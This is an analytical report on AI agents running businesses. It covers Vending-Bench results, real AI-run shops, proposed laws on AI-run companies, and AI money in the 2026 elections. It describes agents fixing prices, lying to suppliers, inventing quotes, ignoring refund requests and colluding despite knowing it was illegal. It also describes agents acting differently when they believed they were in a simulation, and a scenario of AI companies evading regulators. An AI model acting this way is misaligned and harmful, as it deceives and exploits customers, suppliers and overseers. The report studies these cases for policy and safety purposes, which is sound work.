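The score is the agent's bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over five runs, and honesty doesn't count toward it. The agent is told to "do whatever it takes" to maximize the balance, according to Claude World, a website about Anthropic's models.

In the Arena version, several agents run machines at the same location. They can email each other, trade goods, send money and report each other to the management. Customers almost always buy from the machine with the lowest prices. According to the profile *Andon Labs*, the instructions for at least one model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, also included a threat to shut down agents that made too little money.

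### How much the agents earned

Andon Labs tested a series of Anthropic's Claude models in 2026. These are the results for agents that ran a machine alone, along with how the same models behaved across Andon's tests:

| Model | Average final balance, alone | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | $8,017 | Organised a cartel, lied to suppliers, avoided refunds |
| Opus 4.7 | Higher than Opus 4.8 or Fable 5 | Much like Opus 4.6 |
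| Opus 4.8 | Well below Opus 4.7 | Fixed prices, but less often |
| Fable 5 | Well below Opus 4.7 | Started cartels, lied to a supplier |
| Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented quotes, broke truces, ignored refund requests |

Opus 5 multiplied its money by 22 in a year, far exceeding the 100% annual return in the earlier compounding example. But an agent that started with $5 million wouldn't finish with $112 million, because a vending machine can sell only to people who walk past it. Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy would earn about $63,000, more than five times what Opus 5 earned.

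Opus 5 made the $11,182 running alone, though press reports often attribute it to a competition that Opus 5 didn't win. In an Arena round that July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol came first with about $7,400. Opus 5 had about $7,000, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had about $3,200. Opus 5 therefore made over a third less with two rivals than alone. The two set-ups differ in other ways, but competition apparently still cost it a lot of money, even though the agents tried to fix prices.

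### Price floors, agreed and broken

The three agents in that round were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. In TechCrunch's account, which the blogger Manton Reece (2026) quotes, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15 and promised they would all sell out at a profit within a couple of days. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14.

A simple example shows why an agent might do this. Suppose that 90 customers a day buy from whichever machine is cheapest. If all three agents charge $2.15, each sells 30 bottles and makes $19.50 a day. If Sol alone charges $2.14, it sells all 90 and makes $57.60. Even if its rivals responded the next day by cutting prices until nobody made a profit, Sol would already have earned about as much as it would in three days of keeping its promise. Cheating was profitable because everyone was due to sell out within a couple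 of days, but it would lose Sol a lot of money in a cartel that could last all year.

Opus 4.8 fixed prices and, as real cartels do, used threats to deter cheating. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes how it accepted a price-fixing offer, raised its main drinks prices by about 34% and later noted that "the collusion held perfectly". When another agent undercut an agreed price, Opus 4.8 warned that it and its partner had far more money in reserve, and that the other agent would run out first in a price war.

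Opus 4.6 had earlier recruited all three of its rivals into a cartel, which charged $3 for bottled water. Futurism reported that it also steered competitors towards expensive suppliers.

In five Arena runs against Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Fable 5 was the only model that proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did. In a separate set of business simulations, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports cartels in 9 of 12 runs with Fable 5 and 4 of 12 with Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally likely to collude, a gap this large would still occur by chance about one time in ten, so these 24 runs can't establish a difference. Other evidence does suggest that Fable 5 was more inclined to collude. It sent other agents about six times as many emails as Opus 4.8 did, and it wrote about coordination more than twice as often per email.

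Across all the runs with Opus 5, Sol and Kimi K3, Opus 5 broke 11 truces, Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. This gives some support to Assadi's view that AIs would struggle to unite against people, because each would have reasons to cheat the others. But agents whose simulation ends after a year might behave differently if they expected to deal with each other for decades or could check each other's promises.

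### Suppliers, rivals and refunds

Opus 4.6 told one supplier that it was a loyal customer who bought more than 500 units a month exclusively from them. In fact, it had bought from competitors, and it placed only one more order with that supplier. The lie got it a 40% discount. It also cited made-up supplier quotes of 50 to 80 cents for crisps. Fable 5 and Opus 5 invented competing offers too.

Fable 5 planned to become the supplier of one of its rivals, and wrote that this would mean "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain".

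Suppose Fable 5 buys a drink for $1 and sells it to the rival for $1.80. The rival can't charge less than $1.80 without losing money, so Fable 5 has set a minimum on its competitor's price. Fable 5 can then charge $1.79 in its own machine, win the customer and make 79 cents. If the customer buys from the rival anyway, Fable 5 has already made 80 cents, so it earns almost the same either way. Carvalho's hold-up problem, in which an AI supplier raises its price once a firm can't do without it, is similar. The rival in the simulation could find another supplier, so the plan would work only while Fable 5 offered the best terms or the rival didn't look elsewhere.

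Customers also did badly. Opus 4.6 listed refund avoidance among its successful strategies at the end of the year. Opus 5 paid $8.54 in refunds over six Arena runs, while Sol paid $655 and still won, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring customers' emails would save money because there was no clear penalty.

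This saved Opus 5 only about $108 per run, or 1.5% of its final balance in July, compared with paying as much as Sol did.

### Did dishonesty pay?

The subtitle of Andon Labs' report on Opus 4.8, "Better Alignment, Worse Performance", suggests a trade-off. If honest agents earn less, firms that insist on honesty will lose business to firms that don't, and the competitive pressure that worries Critch would work against honest AI.

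The results don't show this very clearly, because Opus 4.8 lost money mainly through incompetence. It sent about thirty times as much cash to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, and in one run it spent over $9,000 on a worthless "membership". It often left its machine mostly empty. When its overpriced Coke stopped selling in the Arena, it refused to lower the price and wrote about "premium positioning".

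Andon Labs suspects that Opus 4.8 was forgetting things, a problem unrelated to honesty. On its highest setting, it wrote about five times as much reasoning as Opus 4.7, so it ran out of room and had to condense its records more than twice as often. It did much better on a lower setting, though still worse than Opus 4.7.

Other models also break the pattern. Fable 5 behaved worse than Opus 4.8 and lost to it in the Arena. GPT-5.5, which refused every cartel, beat them both. An owner choosing agents only by their profits in that contest would have picked the one that didn't collude. Lying to suppliers probably did help, since a 40% discount is worth a lot to a small business, but the models also differ in skill, so comparing them can't show how much. A better test would forbid one model to lie or fix prices in half its runs and compare its balances with and without the ban.

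### Fixing prices without a conversation

Agents that fix prices by email leave a record, but economists had already found that pricing programs could keep prices high without sending any messages.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let simple learning programs compete in a simulated market. The programs began with no knowledge of business. Each kept a table that scored every price it could charge, given the prices it and its competitor had charged in the previous round. It usually chose the price with the highest score, but sometimes tried another at random, then adjusted that price's score according to the profit it made.

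After hundreds of thousands of rounds, prices settled well above the competitive level. The researchers then forced one program to cut its price to see how the other would respond. The other cut its price too, which made the first cut unprofitable, and over the following rounds both gradually returned to high prices. The programs had learned to punish price cuts, although nobody had taught them to and they had no way to make an agreement.

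A shop would need an extremely long time to make hundreds of thousands of price changes, and its market would change in the meantime. Language models avoid this problem because they have already been trained on a great deal of text about business. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) gave pricing decisions to agents based on GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. The agents reached high prices within a few hundred rounds. None of their instructions mentioned collusion, but small differences in wording had a large effect. Agents charged more when told not to undermine profits than when told that undercutting a competitor usually sells more.

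*Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents* describes simulated eight-round auctions in which three buyers and three sellers, all language models, could message each other. Every model used the messages to negotiate price floors and then enforced them. However, the auctions didn't include a simple program that always undercut the others, so they didn't test whether a floor would survive a participant that refused to honor it. GPT-5.5's refusals in the Arena suggest that real markets might include such participants.

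A competition authority could stop the cartels in the Arena by reading the agents' emails, or by forbidding agents at different firms to discuss prices. Neither measure would work on the programs that Calvano and colleagues studied. To catch those, the authority would have to test how each program responds to a price cut, much as the researchers did.

Price-fixing by agents that run vending machines only makes drinks more expensive. It would matter much more if agents in every industry did it and the profits went to the agents' owners, because people would then lose spending power while also losing wages.

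### Real shops and real customers

Agents have done much worse in real shops, and in nearly the opposite way. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs put Claude 3.7 Sonnet in charge of a small vending business in Anthropic's office and called the agent Claudius. Its instructions, which Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, told it to make a profit from popular products and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could search the web, keep notes, set prices and message customers on Slack.

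Claudius lost money. Anthropic reported that employees talked it into giving discounts and free goods, including a tungsten cube, a novelty that staff had started ordering. When someone offered it $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost about $15 online, it said only that it would keep the request in mind.

A second phase went better, but nobody knows which changes helped. IntuitionLabs, a software company, points out that the project introduced a newer model, new instructions, extra tools and additional roles at once.

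Andon Labs also put machines in the offices of other technology companies. By August 2025 it had seven, and its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) gives total sales of more than $14,000, or about $2,000 per machine before the cost of stock. The agents chose the products, prices and suppliers, while people from Andon Labs restocked the machines for a fee. A machine at the *Wall Street Journal* went bankrupt after reporters persuaded the AI to give away all the stock.

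In 2026, an AI manager called Luna, which uses Claude models, was running Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco with human staff. In August it dismissed a worker for the first time, for being late to 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had written a lateness policy but forgot about it until somebody reminded it. Luna gave the worker several warnings and then recommended dismissal. People reviewed the recommendation and carried it out, according to *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026). In September, *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (Slashdot, 2026) relayed a local reporter's view that the shop had no customers and nothing useful to sell, and was losing money fast.

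The simulated agents exploited everyone they dealt with, but the agents running real businesses were often exploited by people. This is partly because the office machines ran on older models, and partly because journalists and AI researchers enjoy tricking chatbots and have far more ways to do it than a simulation includes. Those reasons don't fully explain Luna's problems, since it was operating in the same summer that Opus 5 set its record. A high score on Vending-Bench is therefore weak evidence that an agent could earn money in a real market, which is the first step in the scenario where an AI buys its way to control.

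### Obeying an instruction or pursuing a goal

Andon Labs told the simulated agents to do whatever it took to make money, though nobody asked them to form cartels. If a human manager fixed prices after being told the same thing, the manager and the person who gave the instruction would share the blame. If an owner meant that instruction literally, an agent that formed a cartel would be aligned with the owner and harmful to everybody else.

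Most owners want money, but they also want to keep their customers and stay out of court. The bank balance is a proxy for what they want, and the agents pursued it at the expense of those wider aims. They did this even when they knew a tactic could be illegal. Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, and later proposed price floors anyway. Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", then suggested it later in the same run and thought it could pass for "market stabilization". Thorstad was somewhat reassured by GPT-4o's sensible answer about curing cancer, but these agents also gave sensible answers and then acted against them.

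No agent in the simulation was ever punished, either. In the July tests, every report to the management got the same automatic reply, which said that the management might or might not act, and the management never acted. Enforcement would probably have changed some agents' behaviour. When Opus 4.8 turned down a cartel, it usually wrote that colluding was risky or against the rules, whereas an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had written that "ethics and integrity matter more than short-term gains". Fear of punishment works well when somebody can catch the agent, so an agent like Opus 4.8 would be safest under close oversight, where people least need to rely on its good behaviour. This difference between the models is suggestive at best, because an agent's written reasoning may not reveal why it acted.

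Many of the agents realised that they were in a simulation. Fable 5 considered not paying a refund because the customers were "part of the simulation anyway". An agent may behave worse than it would in a real business if it thinks nobody can get hurt, but better if it suspects researchers are watching, so we can't simply discount the bad behaviour. In the same month as the Arena round, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deception among its recent models. Both results could be right, since a model can be honest with the people it works for and still lie to a supplier in what it thinks is a game.

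Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to make it. Andon Labs speculates that the model avoids misconduct that is easy to detect, such as fraud, but allows itself misconduct that is harder to spot, such as a quiet understanding about prices. Another possible explanation is that fraud came up more often in the model's training as an example of something to refuse. The first explanation, unlike the second, predicts that Fable 5 would refuse to collude if it knew somebody was reading its emails, and would be more willing to commit a fraud that nobody could discover.

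None of this is evidence that the agents had a goal of their own. The profits from their cartels and lies went into the account that Andon Labs had told the agents to fill. The published accounts of Vending-Bench contain nothing like the behaviour in Pinter's model, where an agent diverts computing capacity to a task its owner didn't authorise. Even Fable 5's aim of controlling its rival's supplies is easy to explain as a way to raise the balance. That aim still illustrates Bostrom's point that power over others is useful for many goals, including selling drinks.

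Changing the instructions would help to separate the two explanations. In a different test, the Manager Coercion Benchmark, a clear instruction not to coerce anyone reduced the worst behaviour in every model tested, according to TechRepublic. If a similar instruction against cartels and lying ended most of the misconduct in Vending-Bench, the agents would mostly have been following a badly written order. It would be far more worrying if the misconduct continued, or if the agents began to hide it from their owner.

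The threat of shutdown makes the Arena's results harder to interpret, because an agent trying to please its owner and an agent trying to avoid shutdown would both make as much money as they could. Researchers could distinguish these motives by telling an agent that its owner would earn more if a different model took over the machine halfway through the year. An agent trying only to earn money for its owner would let the other model take over.

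## Whether the law will let AI own and run companies

The simulated vending agents could spend money only because Andon Labs had given them an account, and Luna couldn't fire a shop worker without people's help. AI systems depend on people in this way partly because of the law. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), no AI has legal personhood yet. An AI therefore can't own property, sign a contract in its own name or open a bank account.

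### Why it matters whose name is on the account

Suppose an AI earns $1 million by trading shares. The money has to go into somebody's account, and we can call the account holder Maria. The government can tax Maria, a cheated customer can sue her, and a judge can order her to stop and jail her if she refuses. An AI that wanted to use money to gain control would need someone like Maria from the start. It could avoid banks by using cryptocurrency, since anyone who knows the key to a digital wallet can spend what is in it. But it would still need a person or company to own land or employ staff.

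Maria may not control anything, though. She could sign whatever documents the AI sends her without reading them. If 200 AI-run companies each paid her $500 a year for this, she would make $100,000. She would be like the King in Kulveit's example, because Britain collects taxes in his name but he doesn't control them.

A company can also hide its owner behind other companies. *Multi-Jurisdictional Legal Identity Assurance for Capability Gating* (2026) proposes identity checks that trace the chain of control over an entity and keep the entity inactive if the chain doesn't end with an accountable person. These checks would catch companies that own each other in a circle, but they might not catch Maria, because she is a real person with a real passport.

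A human figurehead who signs for an AI's companies still gives people some protection if she has a lot to lose. If she could go to prison for what the companies did, she would want to know what she was signing, and she would probably not sign for 200 of them. The rules on liability therefore matter as much as the rules on who can own a company.

### Delaware's trial of AI-run companies

Delaware wants to test a company in which an AI is legally the manager. More than two-thirds of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies, are registered there (Quinn, 2026, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*), so other places may copy what it does. The Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission (2025) reported that a subcommittee was working on the idea, and a draft bill followed in June 2026.

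The Delaware General Assembly's draft *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026) would create the "artificial intelligence company", or AIC. An AI agent would run the AIC's business without routine human supervision. The AIC could make contracts, own property and go to court in its own name, for any lawful purpose except banking. The agent could also decide when to pay profits to the owner.

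Each AIC would have exactly one owner, which could not be another AIC. Only organisations could apply to join the trial, so the owner would be something like an ordinary Delaware company. It would have to name a person as its contact, but the draft doesn't require that person to control anything.

State officials would have a lot of power over the trial:

- A committee with ten voting members, including the attorney general and the chief justice, would approve each application. A test could last up to two years.
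- The committee could exempt a company from particular state rules if the agency in charge of them agreed, but not from criminal or consumer protection law.
- The owner would have to be able to shut the agent down, and the agent would have to keep a signed record of everything it did.
- The secretary of state could suspend a test immediately and order the AIC dissolved if there were reasonable grounds to think it was breaking the law or harming Delaware's residents.

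These are strong controls for a few companies, but a committee of ten couldn't watch a hundred thousand. The draft also relies heavily on the secretary of state, who would chair the committee, appoint two of its members and decide how much money an AIC must hold. *Delaware AIC* (Stan, 2026) notes that the current secretary, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, presented the plan with John Nay, the founder of the firm building it. Their Fortune commentary, *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026), argues that giving AI a legal form creates "a defined target" for responsibility and damages.

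An AIC might not have enough money to pay the people it harms. Suppose an AIC has $500,000 and no debts when its agent makes a mistake that costs strangers $2 million. The owner isn't responsible if the AIC was "adequately capitalized" at the time, unless the owner used it for fraud or let it act outside its stated purpose. The victims would then share $500,000. However, another clause requires the owner to keep adding money to keep the AIC adequately capitalized, and creditors can enforce that duty. The victims might argue that this duty covers the missing $1.5 million, or that $500,000 was never enough for such a risky business. The draft doesn't settle either point, but it is still stricter than the rules for ordinary Delaware companies, which don't need any minimum capital.

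Before dealing with anyone, an AIC would have to disclose its owner, the limits on liability, the date the test ends and where to complain, but bystanders would get no such notice. Most records that companies gave the regulators would be exempt from Delaware's public-records law, and the committee would not have to publish its findings until six months after the last test.

Quinn reported on 19 November 2026 that nobody had yet introduced the bill in the General Assembly. In October, the chairman of the US House Oversight Committee, James Comer, asked Delaware's governor for documents about the plan, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026).

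### Argentina's company without shareholders

Argentina's government proposed to go further with a bill that would replace a 1972 companies law and add automated companies, as Muñoz (2026) reports in *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*. The bill's original version would have let a "non-human corporation" own assets and sign contracts without any human shareholders.

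According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans*, even the most autonomous type of company would have required a human representative for anything that needs a person's signature. It would also have required a human promoter with unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation. If the company borrowed $3 million to get started and then failed, the promoter could lose her house. That risk is a much better reason to pay attention than Maria's $500 fee, though the promoter might not be liable for debts the company took on years later.

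People disagree about how radical the bill was. The historian Yuval Noah Harari warned that countries that grant AIs personhood could become "AI states", where non-human corporations would in effect rule the people. The Irish Times' *Argentina's AI chief executives are a scary thought* (2026) replies that corporations already behave like non-human intelligences, since they pursue profit whatever the damage. But a human board can decide to stop. Daniel Vítolo, a former head of Argentina's company regulator, thought the media had exaggerated the bill, since AI is still not a legal person in Argentina. In Perfil's *Ex titular de la Inspección General de Justicia* (2026), he proposes making AI a legal person so that the state can regulate it.

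A Senate committee resumed work on the bill on 11 August 2026, according to Ybarra (2026), in *Senado*. Eight days later the government backed down and agreed that every AI-run company must have a responsible person, according to iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026). The bill was still not law in late September, and despite this concession, experts quoted in ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026) said it would turn the country into a laboratory of "artificial impunity".

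### Companies that could outrun a ban

Dean Ball, who advised the White House on AI policy in 2025, has called for a global ban on fully autonomous corporations. A ban in one country would be easy to avoid, because a company can register in one place and do business in another.

*AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* (Markovic, 2026) reports how Erik Hoel of Bicameral Labs and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute think this might happen. In their scenario, thousands of AI-run companies register in the Marshall Islands and trade in the United States and Europe. When a regulator takes action against one of them, the group goes to court, moves the money to sister companies and sets up new ones to hold it. At least four US states forbid AI personhood, but those laws wouldn't help, because each AI-run company would legally be an ordinary company with software in charge.

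Such companies would also have less reason to obey the law. Suppose a fraud would earn $10 million and carry a 20% chance of a $30 million fine. The expected fine is $6 million, so a company concerned only with money would commit the fraud. A human manager might refuse because they would also face a 20% chance of prison.

*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) is more optimistic about AI-run companies, because a government that creates a company can also dissolve it. But dissolving a company doesn't delete its software. If the AI has already moved its work and money to a company in another country, the first government can only dissolve a company that no longer has either.

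Hoel and Aguirre want every company to have at least one identifiable person who really controls it. They suggest using international standards against money laundering to cut companies without such a person off from banks. This could make a global ban work even if a few countries refused to join, since a company in the Marshall Islands needs a bank that American and European banks will deal with. They admit they don't know how to stop people from taking money to act as the accountable human. A regulator could run surprise tests, asking the named person to stop the company's trading within an hour. Someone who didn't know how would fail, but passing would not show that the person knew when to do it.

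A ban would also have to define "fully autonomous". Argentina's company without shareholders would probably count, but a Delaware AIC might not, even if its owner never looks at what it does, because the owner can dissolve it at any time.

### Which AI did it?

A court can't punish the right AI unless it can tell AIs apart. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine someone asking an AI agent to speed up a home internet connection. The agent makes 17 copies of itself and consults agents from several other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection without permission. The agents that explored the neighbours' networks no longer exist, and none of the others admits approving the plan.

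Arbel and colleagues distinguish two problems for the law. The first, which they call thin identity, is connecting each action by an AI to a human who could have prevented it. The second, thick identity, is working out which AIs form a lasting unit with its own goals. They think thick identity matters because owners won't always be able to control their agents, so the law will need to give the agents themselves a reason to behave. If a court takes money from one AI for what another did, the AI responsible learns that it can avoid punishment.

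One proposed solution is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a company that people own and AIs run. Each A-corp would have a digital certificate, and the law would treat an action as the company's only if it carried the certificate. The AI manager could give other agents limited permissions, for example to spend up to $500 on stock but not to borrow. To find out who was responsible for a contract, anyone could trace its certificate to the human owner.

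For thick identity, the plan relies on self-interest. An A-corp would own the money and computing power that its AIs need for their goals, so its manager would share control only with agents that had the same goals. A-corps that trusted the wrong agents would waste their money and go bankrupt. Over time, each surviving A-corp would behave like a single agent with consistent goals, so nobody would need to decide whether 18 copies were one AI or 18. Fines would influence the survivors because they would have something to lose.

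But this process favours companies with consistent goals, whether or not the goals are good. An A-corp whose goal was to maximise paperclips could survive as easily as one whose goal was to cure diseases. The plan also depends on AI managers being able to tell which other AIs share their goals. Gans argued that an AI might find this nearly as hard as people do, and if he is right, A-corps would keep losing money to their own agents.

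Certificates would be better at regulating contracts than at preventing crimes. An agent would need one to borrow money, but it could guess the password on a neighbour's router without one. Arbel and colleagues expect that too few companies would adopt the system voluntarily, so the law would have to require it. If data centres also refused to run agents without certificates, those agents would have trouble operating at all.

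### Small companies and shared mistakes

Fines influence a company only up to the amount of money it has. Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank shows how owners of AI-run companies could exploit this limit (*Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*, Legal Theory Blog, 2026).

Suppose an owner holds 100 AI-driven delivery vans through one company with $5 million. Each van has a 1% chance per year of causing an accident that costs other people $1 million. The company can expect to pay about $1 million a year in damages, so it would spend $200,000 a year on a system that prevents the accidents.

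The owner then puts each van in a separate company with $50,000. The total capital is still $5 million, but the victim of an accident can now claim only $50,000. The expected bill falls from about $1 million a year to $50,000, so the $200,000 safety system is no longer worth buying. Even with five vans in each company, the expected bill would be only about $245,000. People have done this with ordinary companies too, but each of those needed managers and paperwork, while AI-run companies could cost almost nothing to create.

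Zucca proposes adding up the liability of all the companies that one owner controls, so that the victim could claim against the whole $5 million. Delaware's draft doesn't do this, although its committee could refuse to approve a hundred nearly identical companies, and a $1,000 annual tax on each AIC would make large numbers of tiny ones expensive.

Companies that share an AI model are also harder to insure, because one defect can make them all fail at once. Suppose that 1,000 companies run on the same model, and each has a 1% chance per year of causing $1 million of damage. If the accidents are independent, about ten happen each year, and an insurance fund of $20 million covers them in almost every year. But if they all come from one defect in the model, all 1,000 companies fail together in about one year out of 100. The damage that year is $1 billion, and the fund covers 2% of it.

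Normal insurance rules might not help. One common standard requires enough capital to survive 99.5% of years. If the chance of the shared failure were 0.4% a year, an insurer could ignore it and still meet the standard.

The company that developed the model is in the best position to find the defect, but it may have little reason to. A bank that bundles loans and sells them to investors must usually keep at least 5% of the risk. If an AI developer similarly had to cover 5% of the $980 million that the fund couldn't pay, it would owe $49 million. If the chance of failure were 1% a year, the developer would spend at most $490,000 a year to prevent a loss that costs the victims an average of $9.8 million a year. Zucca concludes that developers should cover nearly all the damage that the companies using their models can't pay for, and hold enough capital to do so.

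This would give developers a very strong reason to be careful, but small developers might be unable to afford it, which would leave the market to a few large companies. It would also be hard to apply to a foreign developer that releases a free model and earns nothing from most of its users. A California law in force since January 2026 is more limited. Markovic explains that, under this law, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI can no longer argue that the AI caused the harm on its own. The law helps victims win in court, but they still need to find a defendant who can pay.

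### Whether competition law would reach them

Critch assumed that competition law wouldn't stop a production web that sold good products cheaply. This is partly true in the United States, where courts have mostly judged companies by their effect on consumers since the late 1970s. In a 1993 case between two cigarette makers, the Supreme Court held that low prices are illegal only if they are below cost and the seller can expect to recover its losses later. An automated firm that sold cheaply because its costs were low wouldn't be breaking any rule.

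But low prices don't protect a firm from every antitrust case. Google's search engine is free, but in 2024 a federal judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly, partly by paying other companies to make its search engine the default. In 2022, a court blocked a merger between two large publishers because authors would probably have received lower advances, so competition law can protect suppliers as well as shoppers. If the firms in a production web signed exclusive deals to keep out rivals, or bought each other, a court could intervene even if their products were cheap.

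Critch's firms have a different advantage because they might not be monopolists. Competition between them pushes people out, so breaking them up could speed this up. The obvious remedy is for firms to agree to automate more slowly, but under competition law that agreement could itself be an illegal restraint of trade. A government would need environmental and property law to stop firms from using up farmland or oxygen.

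Price-fixing is easier to prosecute, at least when agents discuss it. When the vending agents promised each other not to sell below $2.15, they made the kind of agreement the Sherman Act forbids. If real companies had owned the machines, a prosecutor could have used the agents' emails as evidence. The prosecutor would also have had to show that the agents' promises counted as the companies' own, which would be harder if nobody at either company had told the agents to collude or known that they had.

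Under Delaware's draft, an AI agent is presumed to have intended everything it did and any consequences a sensible person would have foreseen. An AIC therefore couldn't easily claim that its price-fixing was an accident. However, the Sherman Act is a federal law, so a state's presumption would not bind courts applying that act.

Programs like those that Calvano and colleagues studied are mostly beyond the law's reach, because they kept prices high without communicating. American courts don't count it as an agreement when competitors only watch and follow each other's prices. A petrol station can legally match the prices of the one across the road, and it can use software to do so. Prosecutors have a better chance when several firms use the same program. In 2024, the US Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents, and accused it of using landlords' private data to help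 them avoid competing. If a thousand shops rented the same agent, prosecutors could look for similar data sharing, but an agent that used only public prices would be harder to challenge.

An AI-run company could also be hard to punish. A person who fixes prices in the United States can go to prison for up to ten years. If an AI-run company fixed prices without any human's knowledge, there might be nobody to imprison, and a company with little money might not be able to pay the fine.

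### A separate market for agents

All of these laws act after an agent has entered the market. Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind suggest in *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) that people could instead design separate markets where agents trade with each other. They classify agent markets by whether they were created deliberately or arose by accident, and by how easily money and problems can pass between them and the human economy. They think we are heading for a huge agent economy that nobody designed, with almost no barrier between it and the human economy.

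A barrier could require agents to trade in tokens instead of dollars, and limit an exchange to converting $1 million of tokens a day. If a shared mistake makes the agents bid a price up a hundredfold and then crash it, they can lose a fortune in tokens, but people lose at most $1 million before someone can close the exchange. The limit would also slow down an AI trying to get rich, because it could take out only part of that $1 million each day, however well it traded. Tomašev and colleagues also suggest giving every user's agent the same number of tokens to start with, so that rich people's agents couldn't simply outbid everyone else's.

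A stronger barrier makes the agents less useful. An agent that books holidays has to pay real hotels, and a firm whose agents could spend only $1 million a day would lose business to firms in countries without a limit. People would also try to get around the barrier. Players of online games have long sold game money for real money, even where the game's rules forbid it, and agents' owners would have far more to gain.

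Agents with a separate currency would also still use resources from the human economy. If tokens could buy computing time, data centres would need land and electricity to supply it, and successful agents would need more and more of both. A government that wanted to keep farmland out of the agents' market would have to limit what tokens could buy, as well as how many dollars they could be exchanged for.

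## Whether governments and voters could keep control

Limits on what AI agents can buy are useful only if governments can pass them over the objections of those who profit from the purchases. A wealthy AI or its owners could fund election campaigns or threaten to take their business elsewhere. The AI could also persuade voters directly, or become so useful to officials that they stopped making decisions without it.

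### What AI money bought in 2026

The US midterm elections of November 2026 were the first general election in which AI money played a large part. Most of it went through super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The biggest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and one national law that overrides the states' AI laws. It started in August 2025 with about $100 million, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Its main donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

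According to Gage (2026) in *The AI Factions*, the side that wanted stricter rules had spent $44.4 million by 6 November, compared with $27.9 million for the side that wanted light regulation.

The most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in New York. One candidate, Alex Bores, had co-written the RAISE Act, a state law on AI. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports that industry super PACs wanted to punish lawmakers who pushed such rules. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

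After that, the AI groups mostly avoided close races. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future entered three and lost all of them. In South Carolina, it spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate. Her opponent called her "Data Center Darline" and won.

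Party probably mattered more than anyone's advertising, so these defeats don't prove that the money had no effect. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and Leading the Future's losing candidates in the three close races were all Republicans. Most of Public First's Republicans also lost, while its Democrats won.

Win rates are even less informative, because a super PAC can raise its own by backing candidates who are certain to win. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, reports that Fairshake, a cryptocurrency network that AI groups have copied, claimed victory in 86 of 93 races. It won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Sherrod Brown of Ohio won even though the crypto industry spent $64 million to keep him out of the Senate.

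A super PAC can also influence politicians without spending anything, if they are afraid of it. Suppose it has $100 million and needs $10 million to seriously damage one legislator. If five legislators are thinking of defying it, each can expect an attack, so they may all back down and it spends nothing. If 200 defy it together, it can attack only ten of them, and each faces a 5% risk. November's results made this fear less reasonable. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expects members of Congress to worry less about the industry's money.

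An AI that owned much of the economy would have far more to spend. The five largest technology companies are spending $27.9 million on infrastructure about every 18 minutes this year. Judging by Ohio, extra money has a limited effect when voters care about the result. It may have much more effect on questions they don't follow, such as the wording of a tax rule or who sits on a committee. Fairshake's one victory in a competitive general-election race helped keep a member of the Senate Banking Committee in office. Lobbying is also harder to measure than campaigning, since a clause that lobbyists keep out of a bill never comes to a vote.

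### Whether companies can leave

Companies often warn that strict rules will drive them abroad, and *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) cites several such warnings about AI. Companies can give such warnings without intending to leave. Whether they would leave depends mainly on whether the rules apply to everyone who sells in a country or only to companies based there.

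Suppose an AI company makes $2 billion a year from customers in one country, and a safety rule would cost it $100 million. If the rule covers only companies based there, the company can avoid the cost by moving its head office. If the rule covers everyone who sells there, the company can avoid it only by giving up those customers, which would cost far more than complying. A country where the company makes only $50 million has less leverage, because leaving would cost the company less than complying. Small countries would therefore need to adopt the rule together.

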